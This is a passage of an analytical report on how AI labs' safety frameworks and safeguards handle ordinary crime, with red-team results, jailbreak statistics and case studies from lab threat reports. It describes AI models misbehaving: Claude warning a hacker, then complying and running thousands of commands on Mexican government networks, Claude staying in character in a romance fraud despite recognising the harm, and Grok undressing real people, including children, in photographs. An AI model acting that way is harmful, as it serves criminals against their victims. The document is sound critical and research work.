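OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows how easily a risk can move from one document to another. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people, and would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. A year later, after OpenAI's obligations had changed, manipulation came back in its legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The danger itself probably hadn't changed much. OpenAI still describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation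 of its approach.

### Six crimes

The labs' division between catastrophe and ordinary crime is clear at the extremes. All five frameworks cover biological weapons, and none covers advice on killing one person.

Ransomware against a hospital is harder to classify. Patients might die, though probably not thousands of them, and the loss would be a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions specified in OpenAI's framework. But the labs apply their frameworks to models rather than to individual crimes. Once a model has crossed a hacking threshold, its safeguards have to cover hacking requests in general, because nobody can tell from the first few whether the target is a power grid or a dental practice. A ransomware gang that tries to use Astra will face protections that OpenAI designed for much larger attacks. If the gang uses an older model below the threshold, the framework requires no protections,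 even though the hospital may suffer just as much.

Something similar may happen with murder. Classifiers built to detect questions about chemical weapons might also block some questions about poisons, but they are unlikely to flag a man's question about how to make his wife's fall down the stairs look like an accident.

In a typical cloned-voice fraud, the offender copies a young man's voice from a video and phones his grandmother to ask for bail money. One such call falls far below every threshold in the frameworks, though a call centre that automated thousands of calls a day might eventually count under Meta's. The frameworks also focus on the most capable general-purpose models. A voice-cloning program can be dangerous without being one of these, and its maker may not have a framework.

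The frameworks also don't cover sexual images of real people, however many are affected. Each image harms one person, and the harms don't add up to the sort of event the labs have in mind.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have made separate promises about child sexual abuse material. They agreed to follow *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, a set of principles that two non-profit organisations, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, published in April 2024. The signatories promised to keep abuse material out of their training data and to release models only after evaluating them for child safety. xAI was not among the first companies to sign. US law also requires online services to report apparent abuse material once they become aware of it.

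| Crime | Is it in the frameworks? | What the labs have publicly bound themselves to do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | Yes, in all five | Test models for the ability, and protect or withhold those that have it |
| Ransomware against a hospital | Only if the model is a capable enough hacker; at Anthropic, only in the compliance framework | The same, for models above the threshold; otherwise forbid it |
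| Cloned-voice fraud | Only on a very large scale, and explicitly only at Meta | Forbid it |
| Advice on one murder | No | Forbid it |
| Sexual images of a real person | No | Forbid it |
| Child sexual abuse material | No | Forbid it; all but xAI also signed the 2024 principles at the start |

Besides forbidding these uses, the labs train their models to refuse such requests, and they ban people who make them. But they have not said in advance how well these measures must work, so nobody can show that a lab has fallen short. The child-safety principles are halfway between the two kinds of document because they include a condition for release but don't specify what result would meet it.

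### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok often did so and posted the results as public replies. Some of the pictures were of children. Within weeks, the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. xAI first limited the feature on X to paying customers, then announced that it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

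xAI already had a rule against this. Its acceptable use policy forbade pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. A lawyer checking whether the company's rules covered the crime would have said yes.

xAI also had a framework, which it replaced with a new version, dated 31 December 2025, while the images were spreading. xAI described the new version as covering "significant risks, including catastrophic risks", under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. Digitally undressing a stranger in a photograph is malicious use by any normal definition, so the first heading was wide enough to cover it.

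The current version better shows what xAI thinks belongs in such a document, because the company wrote it half a year after the scandal. It doesn't mention sexual images or child abuse material. The closest it comes is a sentence in the passage on weapons of mass destruction, where xAI says it trains its public models to refuse people who make a criminal purpose clear. xAI also lists classifiers among its safeguards, but describes them as filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics.

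xAI's framework allows the company to assess risks outside its four main risk areas but does not require it to. The company acknowledges that severe harm may affect "fundamental rights", and says it "may" run extra tests in some situations, including when building a model into its other systems materially increases the risk. Giving a chatbot on a social network the ability to edit strangers' photographs seems like a fair example, but the four main risk areas would not have led anyone to test for it.

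The restrictions in January suggest that xAI could have blocked at least the crudest requests from the start. It might have tested for the problem and released the feature anyway. No framework or usage policy it had published required it to measure how often Grok would comply with such requests, or to delay the launch if Grok complied too often.

### Whether the frameworks should be wider

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, has argued that focusing on hypothetical catastrophes leads people to neglect the harm AI already does. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that the debate over AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction has crowded out discussion of AI systems that armed forces already use for surveillance and choosing targets.

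The argument applies fairly well to crime. Nobody has yet carried out a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon that a chatbot helped to make, whereas the Grok images and the Claude extortion campaign have already had victims. A lab needs a reason to apply its strictest rules to a harm that has had no victims so far.

The labs explain why their frameworks cover only some risks. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it addresses risks "in proportion to their severity", reserves its most rigorous procedures for the most critical threats, and applies other protections before a model reaches any threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) complements the company's other safety practices. Anthropic similarly writes that its usage policy and its research on social effects "address other concerns", and that it wants the Responsible Scaling Policy to stay focused on the risks it considers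 most important.

A narrow framework can also be more exact. Testing whether a model helps novices make a weapon takes volunteers, expert graders and months of work, and a lab could hardly repeat that for every offence in the criminal code. A threshold is also useful only if some models are below it. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing fake message from a bank, so a rule against releasing models with that ability would block almost every model. A lab that put such a rule in its framework would soon have to ignore it, which would make its other promises look weaker.

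I find this persuasive for written fraud and much less so for images and voices. Image editing and voice cloning are separate features, so a lab can delay them or leave them out and still sell the rest of the product. A lab could also put the threshold on the safeguards instead of on the model's abilities, as Meta does with its 80% and 40% for biology. For photographs, it could promise not to launch image editing until the system refuses, say, 99% of requests to undress a real person, including disguised requests. Testers could measure that with pictures of consenting adults. Testing would be harder for child abuse material, because making the images is usually a crime even in a test.

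Labs already do some of this work. Anthropic, for instance, tests its models on child safety before release and publishes results in the accompanying reports. But there is no published score below which the model or feature would be withheld.

The claim that other rules handle the rest is therefore true in the sense that those rules exist. In the formula for the share of offenders a lab stops, $c$ is the share whose crime the rules cover. If a crime counts as covered whenever a usage policy forbids it, $c$ is close to 1 for all five labs. If the lab must also have said what its safeguards must achieve before release, $c$ is probably close to 0, because fraud and harassment are much more common than attempts to build a biological weapon.

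## How well safeguards stop criminal requests

The second of the six conditions, blocking, requires the safeguards to withhold the help a criminal asks for. The best recent results are for hacking. In one test, 74 hours of attacks on a heavily guarded model produced no working exploit from that model alone. The figures for ordinary crime are less reassuring, and a refusal rate doesn't measure the share of criminals who fail.

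Much of the recent evidence concerns Anthropic's Claude Fable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how Fable 5.1's safeguards work and how well they performed in tests the company ran before releasing the model in September. Fable 5.2 followed in November.

### How each layer works

The innermost safeguard is the model's own training. The lab trains the model on many harmful requests paired with good responses, until it declines such requests or steers the user towards something safe. This works best when the request is obviously criminal, as with sexual material about a child. It works badly for fraud, because a payment reminder reads the same whether or not the debt exists.

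A lab can reinforce this training with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Anthropic includes safety instructions in the system prompt for its website claude.ai. Developers who connect their programs to Claude through its API write their own system prompt or use none.

Classifiers are separate from this training. Fable 5.1 screens for hacking in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity instead of its words, screens all traffic. It passes anything that looks related to hacking to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained this classifier on forbidden exchanges, then on variants that imitate jailbreaks, and then on attacks its own automated attackers produced. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because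 those make large-scale abuse possible.

Classifiers suit subjects that few people have an honest reason to ask about. A lab can block nearly every detailed question about making a nerve agent and inconvenience only a few chemists. It can't do the same with network security, because a whole profession needs to ask detailed questions about it every day.

A block usually applies to a single request and leaves the account open. Fable users often still get an answer, but from an older model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Opus 4.8 takes over flagged requests about hacking and Opus 5 those about biology. Anthropic found that this makes Fable 5.1 almost exactly as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, and concludes that it provides no uplift relative to the older model. This is a narrower claim than saying it provides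 no uplift at all. The older models answered some requests that the new one would have refused on its own, though their help may be less useful.

Identity checks tie an account to a person or company, so a banned user can't easily open another. They are useful against crimes that take many attempts or accounts, such as mass fraud, but do little to stop someone who needs only one answer. They also fail when a criminal takes over an honest customer's access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions an extortionist who used a stolen API key for about three weeks.

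Finally, a lab can loosen its safeguards for people it has vetted. Anthropic, for example, sells the same model under two names. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for hacking and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes. Business customers outside the hacking programme can still use Mythos indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs.

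### Requests that serve attackers and defenders

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester and a thief may need the same program and ask for it in the same words. The difference is whether the system's owner has agreed, which neither the model nor the classifier can detect. The same problem arises with fraud, since many employers send their staff fake phishing messages as training.

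If a safeguard asks users whether they have permission, criminals can lie. The offenders in the Cisco Talos logs mostly just said they were authorised. According to Anthropic, the model behind Fable 5.1 accepts such unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which is one reason not to rely on the model's own judgement.

Anthropic sorts hacking tasks by whether defenders or attackers gain more from them. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, because people who have the source code usually maintain the program. It won't look for them in compiled programs, the form in which companies distribute their software, because attackers more often have to work from those. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for searching compiled programs.

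The rule is sensible, but it lets some criminal requests through. Anyone can download the source code of open-source software, which runs much of the internet, so an attacker can ask Fable to find flaws in it just as a maintainer can. The attacker still has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Fable's classifiers are supposed to block that step.

Vetting users handles this problem better than any classifier because it establishes who is asking. But it is slow and probably favours established companies over independent researchers and small charities, who may need the help more.

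### The cost to honest users

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to be cautious when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It said at the time that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal".

Even a low flag rate affects many honest users, because criminals are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every million sessions are criminal and that the classifiers flag 5% of all sessions. Even if the 50,000 flagged sessions include all 100 criminal ones, 499 of every 500 are honest. Anthropic wouldn't count all of these as errors, because it uses "false positive" for a block that the classifier was not meant to make, and it intends to block a lot of legitimate security work.

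Safeguards can also interfere with requests that have nothing to do with dangerous subjects. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a programming test, although the two are the same model and the tasks were unrelated to hacking. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's article described an earlier Claude model stopping partway through an answer about how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. He guessed that the story's genetically engineered characters had triggered the biology filter.

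Refusal training now blocks far fewer legitimate requests than this. In Anthropic's test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% on claude.ai and none through the API. But Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but turns down more legitimate ones too.

In early testing, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, including about 60% fewer for hacking and 40% fewer for biology, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That could be true if most of the requests no longer blocked came from honest users, but the drop alone doesn't prove it, because a weaker classifier would also block fewer requests.

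### Tests of the hacking safeguards

The most direct way to test safeguards is to pay skilled people to try to break them. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 this way in the spring of 2026, according to The Decoder. Three companies tested Fable 5.1 this way before its release, and Anthropic published their results.

| Tester | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | Six hours to develop one jailbreak | It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied |
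| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable alone; four with the help of a weaker model |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | More than 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | An automated attacker with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones |
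| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | An automated attacker with 24 files, each containing a known flaw | No working exploit |

AISI found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole class of requests. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. The test therefore shows how weak the safeguards were when AISI attacked them, but provides little evidence about the version customers got. OpenAI has since released more capable models.

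The comparison favours Fable, but it isn't a fair one, because the teams had different skills and goals, and Anthropic itself had hired Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs. In the four sessions where Trajectory Labs obtained an exploit, the weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that such models could produce comparable results unaided, though the testers did not measure this. If so, Fable gave those attackers little uplift.

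Anthropic also runs its own automated attacker, which can call the guarded model up to 400 times per task. The tasks include ransomware and large-scale data theft, and a program checks whether each attack worked. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5. Anthropic concludes from all this that getting past the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

The company rates jailbreaks by how much ability the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily criminals could find it. This ranking is reasonable, since a jailbreak that yields one outdated trick matters less than one that unlocks everything. The company has found no jailbreak for Fable 5.1 that it would call critical, but there could still be a number of less severe ones.

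Fable 5's history is a reason for caution about safeguards. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on the model because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when the model came back, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". The figure covers only one known technique, and a new one could get past the classifier more often.

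### Biological weapons

Labs have put the most effort into stopping biological misuse, and those safeguards take longer to break. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that his team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. UKTN (2025) reports a roughly 40-fold increase in the time AISI took to find universal jailbreaks.

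AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested. It found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance ($R^2=0.097$), so more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Resistance seems to come from engineering work on the safeguards, and a lab that skips this work can't expect its next model to be harder to break just because it is more capable.

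It is harder to estimate how long a criminal would need. AISI's staff are experts, and labs sometimes give them help that no criminal has. OpenAI says it gave AISI unreleased versions of its biological safeguards to test, along with models that had some protections removed and the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. A novice working alone would presumably take much longer than five hours or give up, but may need only minutes with a jailbreak shared by an expert.

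AISI has continued to find ways to bypass safeguards. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an unnamed system that first refused the testers but, after thousands of automated attempts, gave them instructions for making a lethal mixture at home.

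Some labs publish much less. xAI reported in 2025 that, even without filters, its model answered none of the harmful requests in its tests, and 1% when a jailbreak was used. Stein-Perlman called xAI's claims dubious because the model didn't refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. A refusal rate depends on which requests the tester chooses, and outsiders usually can't see them.

### Fraud, violence and other ordinary crime

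Anthropic's own staff and software produced the system card's figures for ordinary crime. The company tested the model without its classifiers or monitoring, so the figures reflect the effects of the training and the system prompt.

| Test | Size | Refused or handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | 16 policy areas, seven languages | 94.67% through the API; 99.53% on claude.ai |
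| Malicious coding requests | 61 requests, ten runs each | 90.3% |
| Malicious tasks on a computer, such as surveillance and large-scale abuse | 112 tasks | 85.71% |
| Long conversations about child safety | Simulated users who steer towards harm | 84% through the API; 100% on claude.ai |

Out of 1,000 harmful requests, about 53 got a harmful answer through the API and about five on claude.ai. Anyone who builds their own program on Claude can leave out the safety instructions, and criminals have good reason to do so.

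The 94.67% figure probably overstates how much help criminals get. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures concerned illegal drugs, where the model refused the explicit request but then gave detailed harm-reduction advice. A few concerned targeted violence. In long conversations, the model did worse than its predecessor on requests about tracking people and violent extremism. It sometimes helped before it was clear what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

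An average over 16 policy areas doesn't show how the model handles phishing. Refusals are also an awkward measure for fraud, because few fraudsters say what they are doing. A better test would give the model a whole fraud to work on, in the ordinary-looking steps a fraudster would use, and measure how much the model helps. AISI has developed such a method, covering three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

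Davies's figure of ten minutes is probably the most useful single figure for harm outside biology, because it measures what an expert attacker can get, unlike a refusal rate on a fixed list of requests. It dates from 2025, and newer models may take longer to break.

### Why a refusal rate is not a prevention rate

Suppose a safeguard blocks each attempt with a probability of 99%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

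$$1-0.99^{\,n}.$$

If each criminal request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, most people who try 100 times will succeed at least once. The chance of at least one success is about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over 100.

A safeguard that blocks every prompt in a test may still let some through in use. If it blocks all of 6,700 independent prompts, the true success rate for such prompts could still be as high as about one in 2,200, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a program that sends another 2,200 prompts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

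Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the criminal or the lab. Anthropic ran each of the 61 malicious coding requests ten times, and Claude refused 90.3% of the time. If every request had roughly a 10% chance of getting through on each attempt, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once 64% of the time. But the refusal rate would be almost the same if Claude always refused 55 of the requests and always answered the other six, in which case repeating a request wouldn't help.

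Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, a different kind of attack, show how large this effect can be. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey them. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 programming scenarios. With the extra protection switched on, 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 scenarios, but it did so in only 18. In the remaining 22, all 200 attempts failed, because some scenarios were much harder than others.

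The 63% figure may instead be too low for attackers who learn from their failures. They can see what the model refused and adjust, so their hundredth attempt may be far better than their first. Once they have a universal jailbreak, nearly every later request succeeds, and they can share it with others.

Bans change the sum because they limit the number of attempts. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt gets through and $q$ the chance that the lab closes the account after a blocked one. A person with one account who keeps trying until they succeed or lose it succeeds with probability

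$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

With $p$ at 1% and $q$ at 10%, this chance is 9%, compared with 63% for 100 attempts with no risk of a ban. An account lasts about nine attempts on average. If the person can open ten accounts in turn, the chance rises to 62%. The benefit of bans therefore depends on how well identity checks stop banned people from opening new accounts. A lab that blocks requests but never closes accounts gets none of this benefit.

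A lab cannot use any of the refusal rates above as an estimate of $b$, the share of would-be offenders whom the safeguards block. To estimate $b$, it would need to know how often people try, how quickly they learn and how many accounts they can get. Tests that record how many hours an attacker needs, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, come closer to measuring $b$.

### What "none found" supports

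Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The offenders in its cases of criminal hacking and espionage used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic writes that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos" and credits safeguards that greatly reduce those models' ability to do harmful hacking tasks.

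This finding is real evidence because the same investigators found plenty of misuse on the company's other models, so they were looking and could recognise it. They also caught one group using a Fable- or Mythos-class model for illicit distillation (training another model on its answers). The finding is consistent with tests in which professional attackers got little from Fable 5.1.

But criminals had little time to misuse these models. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, days after its launch. Anthropic brought it back around the start of July, so the public had Fable for only about two of the nine months, and Mythos was never open to everyone. Criminals may also have stayed with Opus because it was good enough for them and easier to use.

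A lab can also only report the misuse it notices. If there were $n$ malicious operations on Fable and the lab had an independent chance $d$ of noticing each, it would find none with probability $(1-d)^n$. For ten operations and a 10% chance of noticing each, that probability is 35%, so finding nothing would be unsurprising. If the chance of noticing each were 50%, the probability would be about 0.1%, and finding nothing would be strong evidence that there were fewer than ten. Anthropic hasn't published $d$, which is probably lower for people skilled enough to get past the safeguards.

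The fallback to older models makes the finding harder to interpret. If a criminal asks Fable for an exploit and Opus 4.8 answers, an investigator might reasonably record that as misuse of Opus, even though the customer was using Fable.

The offenders in the report got their help from Claude models other than Fable. Some may have chosen those models because Fable refused them, which would mean its safeguards shifted misuse to the company's other products. A lab that claims its products don't help criminals has to count the least guarded model it sells, even if nobody misuses its other models.

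## What the labs' own reports of criminal use show

The third condition is that the lab notices criminals who get past its safeguards. Most of the public evidence on this comes from the labs' threat reports. These reports show that investigators find serious crime, often after people have been harmed, but they don't show how much crime the investigators miss.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

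*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. Automated safeguards flagged some of them and the company's investigators found others. The study includes only the banned accounts with enough detail to classify what the user had done, so it probably leaves out people who asked for help once or twice.

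Anthropic summarised each user's activity and used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, to classify the 13,873 actions it observed. About 69% of the users had Claude help them develop tools, mostly malware, and 84% used it to evade a victim's defences. Only 54 users, or 6.5%, used it for "lateral movement", or spreading from one computer to others in a network.

Each user also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

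- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the user's intent is, how skilled they are and how they try to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how much the model could help with the harm, and how far the product they used can automate it.
- Impact (up to 30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences.

According to Anthropic, Claude grades the user's technical skill from their prompts and tool use. When the company left this grade out, the accounts stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so having Claude assess criminals it helped probably doesn't distort the results much. A more serious limitation is that Anthropic's own staff and software produce the whole score from conversations that outsiders can't see.

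Guru and colleagues add the three parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so someone who builds working malware gets a substantial score even if Anthropic knows of no victim. This is sensible for deciding which cases need attention, but it means a high score isn't evidence of actual harm.

In the study, the share of users with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, though they add that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

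Better detection could in principle explain the entire rise. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk offenders use a product in each half of the year. In the first half, the lab catches 20% of the low-risk group and 10% of the higher-risk group, so 100 of its 300 cases, or 33%, are higher-risk. In the second half, the lab gets better at spotting serious attacks and catches 25% of the higher-risk group, while still catching 20% of the low-risk group. Now 250 of its 450 cases, or 56%, are higher-risk, although the offenders haven't changed.

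New models could also have raised the scores, because part of the score depends on how much the model can help. Someone who made the same requests in both halves of the year might have scored higher in the second.

There is some evidence that offenders' requests really changed. Requests to list the user accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common, and requests to automate data theft 6.2% more common, while requests for help developing tools fell by 12%. Attackers usually do the first two tasks after they have broken in. But these shifts are fairly small, and could also come from changes in whom Anthropic catches. The study is much better evidence of what Anthropic's investigators see than of how crime is changing.

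### Hacking and extortion

The two best-known attacks of 2025 both had victims before Anthropic stopped them. One was the Claude Code extortion campaign. The other, which Anthropic disclosed in November, was an espionage campaign by suspected Chinese state hackers, who broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. They had set up Claude Code to do much of the work without waiting for instructions.

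Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes a larger set of cases, which the company calls "the most notable and novel" it has found rather than typical ones. One case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. One of the suspected affiliates downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code.

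Once inside their victims' systems, the affiliates also stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. They used one key for about three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a non-profit. A stolen key makes an attacker harder to spot because the traffic seems to come from the customer who owns it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it noticed the misuse itself or heard about it from the customer.

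Before the bans, the affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. In one attack, they went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

In another case, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) ran a month-long hacking campaign alone, entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist pursued 42 targets, including European political parties and news organisations, and broke into at least 14. They took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including data on people's political opinions, then built a dark-web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Closing the hacktivist's access to Claude could not recover the stolen information.

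### Fraud

The largest fraud case Anthropic reported involved a China-based studio with more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people. The studio told users that everyone on the apps was human and charged them to send more messages. It also hired real people for video calls, which made the fake profiles more convincing.

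Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible in any one conversation. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic does not say how much money users lost.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a similar business, a scam network very likely based in Cambodia. The network ran advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed the men to scammers on Telegram, who persuaded them to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers called the final and largest payment "the kill", and had ChatGPT prepare daily reports estimating how much each man could still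 pay.

OpenAI thinks this network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it based that estimate on figures the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which it says it couldn't verify. The true losses could be smaller, because scam workers may well exaggerate their results to supervisors, or larger, if the network did some of its bookkeeping elsewhere.

The same report covers scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that people had lost in earlier scams. They used ChatGPT to translate their messages and produce a fake bar association membership card. This case has better outside support, because the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms issued public warnings. The FBI issued its warning in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report. OpenAI doesn't say when it banned the accounts, so it is unclear whether the company or the FBI noticed the scam first.

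In another case, the first clue clearly came from outside the lab. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that WhatsApp gave the company a lead about a second Cambodian network, which ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated police officers. The network may have contacted hundreds of targets, and some of the conversations suggested that traffickers had forced people to work for it.

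### The theft of Mexican government data

Outsiders found the most important case for judging the labs' monitoring. Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity start-up, reported in February 2026 that someone had used Claude and ChatGPT to break into Mexican government systems. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, Gambit wrote in its full report in April that the campaign hit nine organisations over about seven weeks, from late December to mid-February.

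Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* reports that Gambit found the case because the attacker had left logs of his conversations with Claude accessible online. He claimed to be looking for flaws as part of a bug bounty, in which organisations pay people to report weaknesses. A news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* says that Claude at first warned him about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks.

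Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. OpenAI also banned accounts, and told reporters that it had identified the attempts to misuse its models and that the models had refused. It said it "value[d] the outreach from Gambit Security", in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

Gambit's later report is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. It describes heavy use of both companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, throughout the operation. The accounts could both be correct if the model refused the openly malicious requests that OpenAI identified but still helped with the crime by doing work that looked harmless, such as sorting through data.

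Gambit says the attacker stole nearly 195 million taxpayer records, but SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the claimed breach. Gambit sells security services and benefits from attention, so its figures deserve some caution. Anthropic's decision to ban the accounts is still good evidence that the misuse of Claude was real, whatever the attacker took.

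Anthropic's September report covers the same months but doesn't describe the Mexican case, perhaps because it was already public by then. A reader who relied on that report alone would miss one of the period's most serious known misuses of Claude.

### Who noticed, and how soon

The published accounts leave many of the basic facts about detection unclear.

| Case | Who noticed first | Known duration | Evidence from outside the lab |
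|---|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Unclear | About three weeks on one stolen key | Anthropic doesn't name the victims |
| Hacktivist | Unclear | A month | Stolen data on the dark web |
| Dating apps | Apparently Anthropic | At least two weeks | Anthropic named the apps, so others can look for them |
| Indonesian romance scam | Unclear | Unknown | None specific to the network |
| Fake lawyers | Unclear | Unknown | Warnings from the FBI and a law firm |
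| Second Cambodian network | WhatsApp | Unknown | The lead from WhatsApp |
| Mexican government data | Apparently Gambit | About seven weeks | The attacker's logs |

Other cases have stronger confirmation. In October 2025, OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts whose activity matched attacks that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had described independently. One email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Evidence like this makes it very unlikely that the labs invent their cases. It confirms that particular offenders existed but doesn't show how quickly the labs caught them.

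An offender appears in a threat report only if the safeguards failed to stop him and somebody later noticed. A lab therefore has a point when it presents any of these cases as proof that its monitoring works, as does a critic who presents the same case as proof that prevention failed.

The case for the labs is strongest when they detect a crime before its victims do. Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations, covert campaigns that spread political messages through fake accounts and news sites. Two investigations began with outside tips, one from OpenAI and one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Anthropic says it found the other seven itself. Most of the content attracted little or no real audience, and in several cases Anthropic intervened before it could attract one.

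It's less clear how much credit Anthropic should get for the small audiences, since many such campaigns fail anyway. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and thinks the popularity of the accounts mattered more than the use of AI.

The critics' case is stronger for data theft, because the damage happens so fast. If attackers can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours, a lab that notices them after a day is too late to protect that company, and one that takes three weeks gives them time to attack many more. The same monitoring can work well against slower crimes. A romance scam may take weeks to reach its largest payment, so noticing it after a few days could save most of the money.

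Even a successful investigation may come too late to undo what the model helped build. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, with a feature that avoided the legal requirement for a court order. The system runs on the agency's own computers with a local AI model, so the ban didn't stop it. When Anthropic writes that it "disrupted" an operation, it generally means it closed the accounts, which may or may not end the harm.

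### Old methods and growing uplift

OpenAI and Anthropic describe AI's effect on crime quite differently. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that offenders "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive capabilities from its models. Anthropic wrote eleven months later that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed groups and individual hackers.

Part of the difference is what counts as uplift. Anthropic agrees that most of the attacks it saw used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and phishing, but it counts speed and scale as uplift too.

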